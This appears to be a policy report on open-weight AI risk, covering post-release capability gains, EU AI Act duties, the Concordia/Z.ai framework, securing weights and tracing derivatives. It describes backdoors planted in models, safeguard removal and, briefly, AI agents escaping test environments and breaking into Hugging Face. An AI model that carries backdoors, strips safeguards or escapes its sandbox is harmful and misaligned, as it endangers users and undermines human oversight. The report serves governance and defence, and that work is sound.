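A reviewer who relied on CyberGym would have seen a gain of only about seven points, but the score on ExploitBench more than doubled, and the model solved more than three times as many tasks on ExploitGym. Even a careful and correct review of GLM-5.2 in June could have been a poor guide to what the same base model could do in August.

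The scores come from Z.ai, and the model card describes the test conditions for GLM-5.3 in much more detail than those for GLM-5.2, so some of the gap may be due to different conditions. GLM-5.3 also did better in outside tests, though these mostly measure general usefulness. Artificial Analysis put it seven points above GLM-5.2 on its intelligence index, and the news site KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second and GLM-5.2 fifth on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects.

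Few people who download weights could repeat this, and a lone hacker with a rented server has nothing comparable to Z.ai's resources. *GLM-5.3*, in the newsletter Interconnects, quotes Z.ai's explanation that it used "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute". Z.ai has built language models for years and works closely with Tsinghua University, and the technical report behind the series, *GLM-5* (2026), has well over 100 authors.

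Other AI companies and some governments have the expertise to train a copied model further, and GLM-5.2's licence let anyone do so. That expertise may also become easier to get. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could make, so it had AI agents build them and another agent check that the tasks were solvable and grade the attempts. Z.ai also tested GLM-5.3 on PostTrainBench, which measures how well an AI agent can train another model further. Its score of 39.8 is hard to translate into a level of risk, but an assistant that gets better at this work will help people who could not do it alone.

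Z.ai ran a new round of safety evaluations on GLM-5.3 before publishing it, though it never released the results. An outsider who improves GLM-5.2 in the same way does not have to run any. When the GLM-5.3 model card showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, Hugging Face listed 37 compressed copies and three further-trained versions. Those counts exclude versions that people made and kept private.

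### Longer runs, better tools and cheaper computing

A model can also achieve more without any change to its weights. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is slower, went from 36 to 70. Because the number of tasks solved within a time limit depends on the model's speed, an attacker could get more out of the same weights by using a faster server or paying for a longer run.

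The evidence on better tools is less direct. GLM-5.3's ExploitGym and CyberGym scores and its FrontierSWE ranking all come from running it inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which lets a model read files, run commands and try again after a mistake. Each result therefore measures the model and the tool together, and Anthropic can update the tool at any time. Poor use of time and tools caused many of the hacking failures in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, which suggests that better software could help a lot. But the ExploitGym tests changed only the running time, so they do not show how many points a better tool would add.

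The price of a given level of ability is also falling. GLM-5.3 tied K3 on Artificial Analysis' index at $0.68 per task, compared with $0.84 for K3. The cloud company Vultr, which sells access to such models, describes GLM-5.3-Flash, with only 320 billion parameters, as better than GLM-5.2 and substantially cheaper to run. Interconnects expects models with strong hacking skills to keep getting smaller, and so easier to modify and run. A review that relied on expensive hardware to keep most people from misusing a model would be out of date fairly soon.

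### A model that passes its limit in month six

This example uses invented numbers to show how several moderate changes can add up. A developer scores its models from 0 to 100 on a safety test and considers any model scoring above 80 too dangerous to publish. Its new model scores 60, which looks like a comfortable margin, so the developer publishes the weights.

Soon afterwards somebody removes the safeguards, which raises the model's score by 5 points because it no longer refuses parts of the test. Better tools add 1 point a month. In month six, a well-funded group trains the model further, which adds another 10 points.

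| Month | Released model | Safeguards removed | Better tools | Further training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 66 |
| 3 | 60 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 68 |
| 5 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 70 |
| 6 | 60 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 81 |

No single change would be enough. Without the further training, the score would not have passed 80 until month 16. A reviewer who repeated the test in month five would have found 10 points to spare and might have concluded that the next check could wait a year.

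A worst-case test before release could have found the gains from removing safeguards and from further training. The model would have scored 75 and passed, but gains from tools would still have pushed it over the limit of 80 in month six. The developer would also have needed a margin for those later gains. Tools add one point a month, so a review meant to hold for three years needs a margin of 36 points for tools alone, and the worst-case score at release could be no higher than 44.

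Real gains are much less regular than this. Further training may help a model use its tools, making the combined gain larger than the sum of the two, or the gains could overlap and add up to less. Ten points is also a guess. Z.ai added 30 points on ExploitBench in about two months, while an amateur might add none. Reviewers would probably benefit most from writing down how fast they expect each kind of gain to arrive, so that somebody can check the estimates against what happens.

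### What a provider and a publisher can do in month six

If the same developer had hosted the model and kept the weights private, users could still build better tools around it, and some might get past its safeguards. At worst, the score in month six would be 71, because outsiders could train the model only on the developer's servers. The developer could refuse training jobs that looked dangerous and repeat the test every month with the newest tools. If the score got too close to 80, the developer could add a filter, limit the model to vetted customers or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

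A developer that runs its own model can also learn from misuse. When Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic could discover this partly because it runs the model itself.

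A developer that publishes a model's weights may not know six months later that someone has altered them. If it finds out, it can warn users and defenders and ask websites to remove the altered version, but people who have already downloaded that version can keep it.

The provider's advantage depends on its willingness to use it and to tell others. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits, found that no contract guaranteed auditors a stable hosted model or a notice period. Providers that announced a change did so on a website, so an auditor who looked only at the model's answers could miss it. In both cases the researchers could check, the provider did not keep to the notice period it had promised. One model's pattern of bias changed within a year although its name stayed the same.

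An auditor can keep a copy of published weights, run the same test on it two years later and know that the model is identical. Interconnects mentions AI researchers who kept using GLM-5.2 partly because nobody could change the model they were running. But the auditor's test result applies to the auditor's copy, and other people may be running a modified version.

### Outsiders who find and fix flaws

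Public access also helps people improve a model's safety. Even in their critical letter to Meta, Blumenthal and Hawley acknowledged that many experts made a compelling case for it because a larger community can expose a model's weaknesses and find fixes. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that open models let people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Dario Amodei of Anthropic disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely, but neither he nor the companies gave measurements.

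Whether a repair is installed after a model's weights have been copied depends largely on who the flaw harms. If a model has a backdoor that could harm the business using it, an outsider who finds the backdoor can publish a repaired version, and the business has every reason to install it. If the problem is that the model can help somebody attack a stranger, the attacker would have to install the repair and does not want it. Outside scrutiny therefore protects a model's users much better than their possible victims, although defenders can use its findings to prepare.

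Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that people should not equate models without refusals with harmful models, because refusals also block useful work. The company's staff ran into this when hosted models refused to help them investigate the July break-in. A score that counts every lost refusal as added danger will overstate the risk of some altered versions, and this could apply to some of the 5 points in the example.

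### When newer models overtake old copies

An old model also matters less as better ones appear. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai presented GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as the highest-ranked open model on three tests of long coding projects. By late August, anyone could download GLM-5.3 or the smaller Flash version instead. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) studies how researchers adopt and abandon language models, and its title suggests turnover is getting faster.

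In the example, if the best open model scores 90 by month six, an attacker has little reason to spend money raising an old one to 81, and the developer could fairly say that its model adds almost nothing to the danger. Defenders should then probably spend their time on the newer model. But the limit of 80 stood for a level of harm that the developer considered unacceptable, and a model that scores 81 can still be used to do that harm when others score 90. Attackers might even prefer the older model if it runs on hardware they already own.

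Blumenthal and Hawley warned that models like LLaMA would always be available to criminals, which is very likely true of the leaked LLaMA files. But LLaMA has since been surpassed, as supporters of open models would predict. A criminal who wants help with a scam today can download a much better model, often with the safeguards already removed.

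## Duties over a model's whole life under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess them before release and to keep assessing them afterwards, since a single test would miss later changes. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the duties, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a provider can meet the duties for the most capable models. The Code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Companies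 that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply, and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

### Which models count

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their unusually advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as multiplications). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will, which may be before training starts.

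The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for an exception, since a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

That power could matter for models like gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released three days after the duties took effect in August 2025. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100 hours for the model. An H100 processor performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so those hours probably came to less than 7.5 × 10^24 operations. That total is below the threshold, unless OpenAI's figure leaves out work that the Commission counts, such as generating private training data.

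The Act exempts providers of openly licensed models from three duties. They do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, prepare information for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemptions end once a model counts as posing systemic risk, as Article 53 states for the two documentation duties. The American framework of August 2026, by contrast, apparently leaves out open models however capable they are.

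The exemptions depend on a model's licence as well as on whether its weights are published. A research-only licence like LLaMA's would disqualify a model, and so would a licence that requires some businesses to make a separate commercial agreement, as Moonshot's does for K3. It is less clear whether Z.ai's security review for very large hosts would disqualify a model, because the Commission allows proportionate safety terms but objects to restrictions that depend on the number of users.

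### What happens before release

A provider that follows the Code starts with a framework that explains how it will judge risk. The provider must approve this framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The framework must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and large-scale manipulation of people. For each, the provider defines measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached.

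The provider then tests the model, using testers who must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the attackers they have in mind. The testers get access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 eleven days after announcing the model. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the provider cannot find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process.

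If the provider does not find the risks acceptable, it may not proceed until it has reduced them and assessed them again. The judgment must include a safety margin for flaws in the tests, people bypassing the safeguards, and abilities that improve after the assessment. The developer in the month-six example needed such a margin, but the Code does not specify its size.

The provider explains its decision in a Model Report, which resembles a safety case. The report gives the test results, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's reasoning would no longer hold. The provider sends the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can accept the full version up to 15 business days late if the provider sends a shorter one without delay.

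This timing is reasonable for a hosted model, because the provider can still withdraw it if the AI Office finds a mistake. With an open-weight model, officials might read the full evidence three weeks after the first downloads. The Commission does not have to approve a release, so the provider decides whether the model passes the gate. The AI Office encourages informal cooperation during training, which is probably the most useful time for officials to raise objections to an open-weight model.

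The Code also has a stricter version of the marginal-risk comparison that OpenAI and Thinking Machines used. A provider can skip some requirements if its model scores no higher than a reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error. The reference model must have gone through the full process or been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, and the provider must know it well. In the example of six releases that each added three points, a developer could use this exemption only by arguing that three points did not materially increase the risk. If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the provider has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped.

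### What reopens the assessment

The provider must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for release has become materially weaker. The Code gives five examples:

- one of the conditions that the provider listed in its report has come true
- the model's abilities have changed, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer
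- people are using the model in a materially different way
- a serious incident or a near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- better test methods, or other developments, suggest that the original assessment was wrong

If the provider changes the model itself, it must finish a new assessment before it offers the changed version. It must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the models have not changed or it will release a more capable one within a month.

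This is more specific than the guidance that Lugo and Davis found for US defence programmes, though "materially" still leaves much to the provider's judgement. The rules also work much better for hosted models than for models with published weights. In the month-six example, a provider would have to reassess its hosted model as users' tools improved. A developer that had published the weights would have the same duty, but might never learn that a group had trained a private copy further.

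The Commission counts everything a provider builds from the same large initial training run as one model. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so under this reading they would be two versions of one model, and the second would need a new assessment before release if the model posed systemic risk. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance. The Commission applies this deadline to the model's whole life, so under the same reading a company could improve an older model considerably before having to comply.

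### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, the Code requires providers to look for evidence that the risk has become unacceptable. A provider that hosts its model can study how people use it, while one that has published the weights can search public code, malware and online forums for signs of misuse. Both must normally give independent researchers free access to their most capable version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards.

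Under the Code, this monitoring lasts until the model's "retirement" from the market. A hosted model is probably retired when its provider switches it off. The end is less clear for an open-weight model, because other companies may keep offering copies after the developer takes down its own page.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm and runs from the day the provider learns that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

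Providers must report certain breaches, including theft of the weights, within five days. A report of theft may be the most urgent of all, because officials would have very little time to warn others before the thief shared the file.

### Protecting weights from theft

Theft would bypass every release gate and any safeguard that runs on the provider's servers. The most valuable files to steal may be the ones that a review kept private. A developer that trains a model to help with attacks as a worst-case test creates another target, and has to keep that copy safe or delete it.

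*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes five levels of protection, each meant to stop stronger attackers than the level below. The Code suggests the report as a reference.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
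| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

At the lower levels, a company mostly needs the security any well-run business should have, such as prompt software updates and a second login step besides a password. At level three, it must also limit which employees and programs can reach the weights. Level five requires extreme measures, such as keeping the weights on a completely isolated network, and RAND thought no company could reach it yet.

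The Code requires providers to protect their models against insiders and against outside attackers who are not working for a state. It describes those outsiders as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, which nearly matches RAND's level three. Providers must also consider other attackers they expect, which could include foreign intelligence services, but the Code does not set a minimum for them.

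The required protections include a register of every device that stores the weights, strong encryption, background checks on staff with access, and alerts when somebody copies the weights to an unapproved machine. The Code also suggests limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model the size of GLM-5.3 takes up about 753 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and a thief could copy it in under two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. At a limit of one gigabyte an hour, the theft would take about a month, and the security team would have a much better chance of noticing.

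The security duty lasts until the weights "are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Guarding a file that anyone can download achieves nothing, but the duty should continue for versions that the developer keeps back. If Moonshot followed the Code, publishing K3.1 Pro would not end its duty to protect the unfiltered version.

A model is also exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The argument is that its theft would add little marginal risk, since a thief could get a better model for free. But each strong open release raises the baseline, so providers can stop protecting more of their hosted models under the Code. The exemption also does not say which capabilities to compare. A model could be worse than the best open model at most tasks but better at designing a pathogen, and its provider would be wise to keep protecting it.

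### When a modifier becomes the provider

Anyone who modifies another company's model can take on the duties of a provider. The European Commission considers this justified only if the change significantly affects the model's general abilities or its systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, it checks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

Suppose a model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, which puts it above the systemic-risk line. A hospital group that trains the model further on medical records with 2 × 10^24 operations does not become its provider, because it used less than a third of the original amount. A technology company that uses 1.2 × 10^25 operations, more than a third, does become the provider. It must notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk.

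If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the general 10^25 FLOP threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model in the example would therefore count as its provider if the original developer kept the training compute secret, but not if the developer published it.

The European Commission's test is easy to apply and spares small companies a lot of paperwork. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as exceptional for someone who modifies a model to become a provider. However, the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. The attack in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, used only about 0.06% as much text as the original training. Because computing grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, the attack would have had to be about 600 times as large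 to reach the threshold.

Removing a model's refusals can take even less compute. The Commission calls its one-third compute threshold "indicative", so it could argue that a smaller but dangerous change also makes someone a provider, but it has so far given no sign that it intends to. The original provider must still consider such attacks before release. After release, someone who makes a dangerous derivative may have none of a provider's duties.

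### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand information and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 92, the AI Office can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model and its source code.

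The Commission's strongest power is in Article 93, which lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall its model. A provider that does not comply risks a fine. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make any promises the provider offers there binding. Article 93 is a clearer legal basis for withdrawing a model than the export controls the US government used to withdraw Fable 5, although the process could well be slower.

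So far, the Commission has mostly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. According to Mondaq, one set of requests dealt with security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab48, so the EU is at least trying to reach developers that the voluntary American framework does not cover.

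On November 6, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Incident reports are therefore incomplete even for hosted models, where the provider has the logs.

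The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). By early December, the Commission did not appear to have fined a provider or ordered a recall under these powers.

### What a recall could achieve

Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, but not for the models inside them. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting a system back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. These definitions suit a hosted model fairly well because the provider can switch it off.

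The Commission's recall orders do not work for weights that people have already downloaded, because the provider who receives the order cannot collect the copies. Even a recall of GLM-5.3 eight days after Z.ai published it would have come after more than 94,000 downloads.

A recall could still be useful without reaching every copy. The provider could take down its own files, stop selling access, and ask Hugging Face and the cloud companies to remove theirs. Most businesses would then stop using the model, because few banks or hospitals want to depend on software that regulators have ordered off the market. The order could also cover later versions from the same provider, since the Commission treats everything built from one initial training run as the same model. If the Commission had recalled GLM-5.2, for example, Z.ai could not easily have avoided the order by publishing GLM-5.3.

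Hosts and sellers are harder to bind than the provider. Article 93 does not mention them, and a cloud company that got the weights under a permissive licence might refuse a request to remove them. However, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU can be the provider of that AI system, with its own duties. The Commission also treats such a company as the provider of the model itself if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market. The Commission wrote that rule for models that developers had offered only outside the EU, but it could perhaps extend the rule to models that developers had withdrawn, which would let it act directly against the sellers.

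If nobody who altered the model used enough computing to become a provider, the original developer may be the only company the Commission can order to recall the derivatives. The developer may not be able to find them, given the gaps Xu and colleagues found in the public record. A recall would therefore work best in the first days after release, before people have made many derivatives and while most users still get the model from a few known websites.

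## Assurance shared among developers, hosts and the users of copies

A recall order can reach the developer and a few large websites, but not people who already have a copy of the weights. Several proposals therefore give part of the security work to the platforms that distribute weights, the researchers who study them, the organisations that run their own copies, and the people who defend computer systems.

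### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It adapts an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab, under which developers could check users' identities, filter requests and monitor how people used a model. A developer loses all three controls when it publishes the weights.

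Z.ai publishes the kind of model the framework covers, and three of the eight named contributors work there. The company therefore knows the practical problems well, but it also has an interest in rules that its own releases would pass. Z.ai does not promise in the document to follow the framework.

The framework applies only to open-weight models that come close to the best models in some dangerous ability, so that smaller projects do not face the same burden. It leaves out the risk of humans losing control of AI, because its contributors found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse. For the risks it does cover, developers should consider four dimensions:

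- the deployment environment, meaning where people use the model, and under what rules and oversight
- the threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm, including criminals and ordinary malfunctions
- the enabling capability, meaning what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model after further training
- societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

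The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth, resilience, determines how much a society can absorb. A model crosses the limit when its risk exceeds what society can absorb. Concordia AI and Z.ai want developers to make one overall judgment instead of scoring each dimension separately, and they provide no scale.

Suppose a model could help a gang break into the old control software of water plants. If the plants replaced that software over the next year, the model could fall back below the limit. But a file on a public website is available in every country on the same day, and some countries will have replaced the software while others have not. Concordia AI and Z.ai write of "the receiving society" without explaining whose resilience should count. A cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared country.

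### Why open weights get a lower limit

The framework distinguishes four kinds of user: ordinary people who run a model as it is, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of the model's developer. A hosting provider can accept some and turn others away, but a public release reaches them all at once. One group can also benefit from another's work, since a professional team has to remove a model's safeguards only once before ordinary users can download the altered version.

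Concordia AI and Z.ai conclude that an open-weight model should count as too dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. In a hypothetical case, a developer willing to host models that score up to 80 on a test of dangerous ability might publish the weights only of those that score up to 65. Their framework does not suggest how large the gap should be, but it allows the limit for open weights to rise over time if the people who use and study such models get better at finding threats.

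Another, more lenient part of the framework sets the amount of testing by comparing a model with the best closed models, so a release well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. That baseline keeps rising, as it does with marginal risk, so a developer would also have to apply the lower limit.

### Green, yellow and red zones

A developer uses these judgments to place its model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if somebody strips out the safeguards or trains the model for harm, so the developer may publish the weights with ordinary documentation. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if both the developer and the hosting platforms take precautions. The developer might give vetted researchers access, or host the model while deciding whether to release the weights. In the red zone, where a model has crossed a set limit in a field such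 as biology or cyberattacks, the developer suspends the release and re-evaluates the model.

A hosted model can stay in the yellow zone for years, but publishing its weights without restrictions ends the provider's controls, so a yellow model logically needs to become green first. Concordia AI and Z.ai present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access and write that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They do not state which zone the model was in, and outsiders cannot check because Z.ai has not published the safety results.

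The framework states that if a published model turns out to be red, nobody can reverse the release, so the response has to come from the wider "ecosystem". That could include platforms that remove files, companies that repair their systems and researchers who look for dangerous derivatives. The framework does not assign these jobs or set a deadline. A developer could at least agree in advance with the main platforms on whom to call and what evidence the platforms would need to act.

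### What should reopen a review

Under the framework, developers should repeat the relevant tests after a material change in a model's training data, later training stages, architecture, tool use, ability to act as an agent, or release method. These triggers are sensible. They would require new tests for GLM-5.3 because Z.ai added training to GLM-5.2, and arguably again when a hosted model becomes downloadable.

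These triggers are all changes that the developer makes, so none covers a stranger who trains a copy or a new tool that makes every copy more capable. Developers should periodically check whether the general rise in capabilities has shifted the right limit, but this affects only future releases. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by allowing serious incidents and new ways of using a model to reopen an assessment.

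*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) proposes four events outside the model itself that should reopen a release decision: new weights from a foreign developer, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people have removed safeguards, and a failure to deliver promised protections. On cost, the paper cites estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute that one long simulated network attack would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are advertised prices for different models at one time, so they do not show that the cost fell, but a review that relies on one model's price could be badly wrong about another model.

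The developer pays for a new review and has to find out that one is needed. The framework suggests watching for indirect signs, such as misuse of similar hosted models, altered versions on public websites and shared incident reports. If the review goes badly, the developer can change the next release and warn defenders, but an attacker with a copy can ignore the result.

### Platforms that remove models or check users

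According to Concordia AI and Z.ai, the main remaining places for identity checks and monitoring are the businesses that deploy the models and distribution platforms such as Hugging Face, GitHub and the Chinese site ModelScope. A platform can limit some downloads to approved users. It can also remove a dangerous derivative, which the original developer usually cannot do.

The number of models makes it hard for hosts to check what they distribute. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reports that the platform has more than 3 million models and 18 million users. Casper and colleagues report that such platforms can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. They also note that thousands of public text models exist specifically to answer requests that the originals refuse. A title or description may identify some of these, but finding hidden abilities requires testing.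 Testing what a model could do after modification also requires training it further, which costs far more than a scan.

The platform pays for this work, and users give up some privacy if they have to prove who they are. Removal mainly deters casual misuse and makes a dangerous file harder to find. A determined person can get a copy elsewhere, and identity checks fail once a single approved user passes the file on, as happened with LLaMA.

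Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* said the purchase was expected to be completed in December. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that the platform will stay open to every model builder. Strict controls on downloads could reduce Nvidia's chip sales, so platforms have good reason to publish their rules for removing models and the number they remove.

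### Tracing derivatives by watermark or ancestry

Researchers have two main ways to find out where an altered model came from. They can look for a watermark that the developer added, or compare the weights of two models for signs of common ancestry. Either method could help when a derivative's page doesn't name its parent model, a gap that Xu and colleagues found on Hugging Face.

Some watermarks leave a faint pattern in the text a model writes, but they depend on separate software that users can switch off. Others are built into the weights, either as an unusual response to a particular input or as a slight pattern in the numbers. Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes, such as compression, further training and merging, can make current watermarks undetectable. No standard test measures how long a watermark survives a realistic series of changes, so there is no agreed failure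 rate.

Checking whether two models share an ancestor needs no advance preparation and takes fairly little compute. Doing it for millions of models, with potentially thousands more every day, is difficult. Existing methods also mostly assume one parent, so they do not handle models merged from several. They work poorly on distilled models, which need not share any weights with their source, and on models whose origin someone has deliberately hidden.

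Even a good test for descent from a dangerous model could produce many false alarms. Suppose 3,000 of the 3 million models on a platform descend from a dangerous model, and a test finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would find 2,700 real descendants and flag about 30,000 unrelated models, so only about one flag in twelve would be right. The platform would do better to use the test to choose models for closer inspection, starting with those that have many downloads, than to remove every flagged model.

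A more ambitious idea is proof of training, in which a developer would use cryptography to prove that it had trained a model in a certain way without revealing the data. Moonshot, for example, could prove that it had left hacking material out of the training data for K3.1 Pro. But Casper and colleagues think the method takes too much computation to be practical for large models today, and it works best for simple claims, such as whether a certain document was in the data.

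Developers would pay to add watermarks or produce proofs, and platforms or researchers would pay to search for derivatives. Tracing a model's ancestry in these ways could help investigators after an incident and help companies enforce licences, but it wouldn't stop anyone from running the model.

### Checks by organisations that run copies

Organisations that run their own copies of a model have the strongest reason to check them. Microsoft and Nvidia published guidance for these organisations in October 2026. Microsoft describes it as a shared list of risks, tests and controls. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the guidance covers 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, harmful content, people's interaction with AI, and bias.

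The main advice to companies is to find out where a model file came from before testing what it does. A developer can sign a model by combining the file's digital fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. If a model has no signature, the company should record that as an open risk. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025) describes how Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue.

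Signatures address the swap in the depot example, because the derivative would fail a check against the original developer's signature. Someone would then have to decide whether to trust whoever made the derivative. But a signature does not show that a model is safe, because its maker could have signed it with a backdoor already inside.

Help Net Security describes two recent experiments that show how serious a hidden backdoor in a model could be. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to plant one in an Alibaba model, which then disclosed a software project's passwords when its input contained the trigger. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Neither experiment was an attack on a real company, but ordinary use might well not have revealed either backdoor.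 Microsoft has published research on a scanner for backdoored open-weight models, which could help if it works on backdoors its makers have not seen.

Microsoft and Nvidia also warn that further training, merging or compression can weaken a model's protections without hurting its performance. A company should therefore test the exact version it will run, including any compression, because results for the original may not apply. After installation, it should keep watching for new variants, newly found flaws and changes at the site the model came from. It should also keep filters and access limits that it can update faster than the model.

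These checks take a lot of work, and the company using the model pays for it. Shared tools could reduce the cost. On December 1, Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a free collection of tests and training methods that it developed with Microsoft and other companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis now uses Nvidia and Microsoft's list of risks in an index that compares models on both harmful and legitimate requests. The index may help a buyer choose a model, but it does not replace a test of the buyer's own version.

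In *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026), Cisco suggests that buyers ask for a bill of materials for each model, a list of what its makers built it from, and check the claims technically where the risk justifies it. A buyer can learn which laws apply from the publisher's country, but the publisher may have built its model on weights from another country.

Microsoft and Nvidia have a commercial interest here. SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026) reports that both signed the July 2026 letter against restricting open weights, and guidance that makes careful use look manageable supports their case. The advice is still sound, but it only protects an organisation from its own copy of a model, since an attacker who wants a dangerous model has no reason to check signatures or install filters.

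### A head start for defenders

Defenders can also get a model before everyone else. Thinking Machines compares this to telling a software company about a flaw privately so that it can publish a fix first. Thinking Machines would add a stage between hosted access and open weights, in which vetted defenders train the model further on the developer's servers. They could build better defensive tools while the developer watched for misuse and could still cut off access.

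Commey's paper is a mathematical model of whether such a delay helps. It compares four policies:

- hosted or otherwise controlled access only
- early access for selected defenders, followed by open weights
- immediate open weights with safeguards
- immediate open weights with few restrictions.

The people affected are sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get, and defenders.

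The most important assumption is that sophisticated attackers and defenders can each find an adequate substitute while the developer withholds the weights, for example by using another company's model or, in the attackers' case, stealing one. Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of success per unit of time, independent of the other group. In the baseline case, attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find one and defenders about 1.43 years, so withholding the weights gives attackers an advantage.

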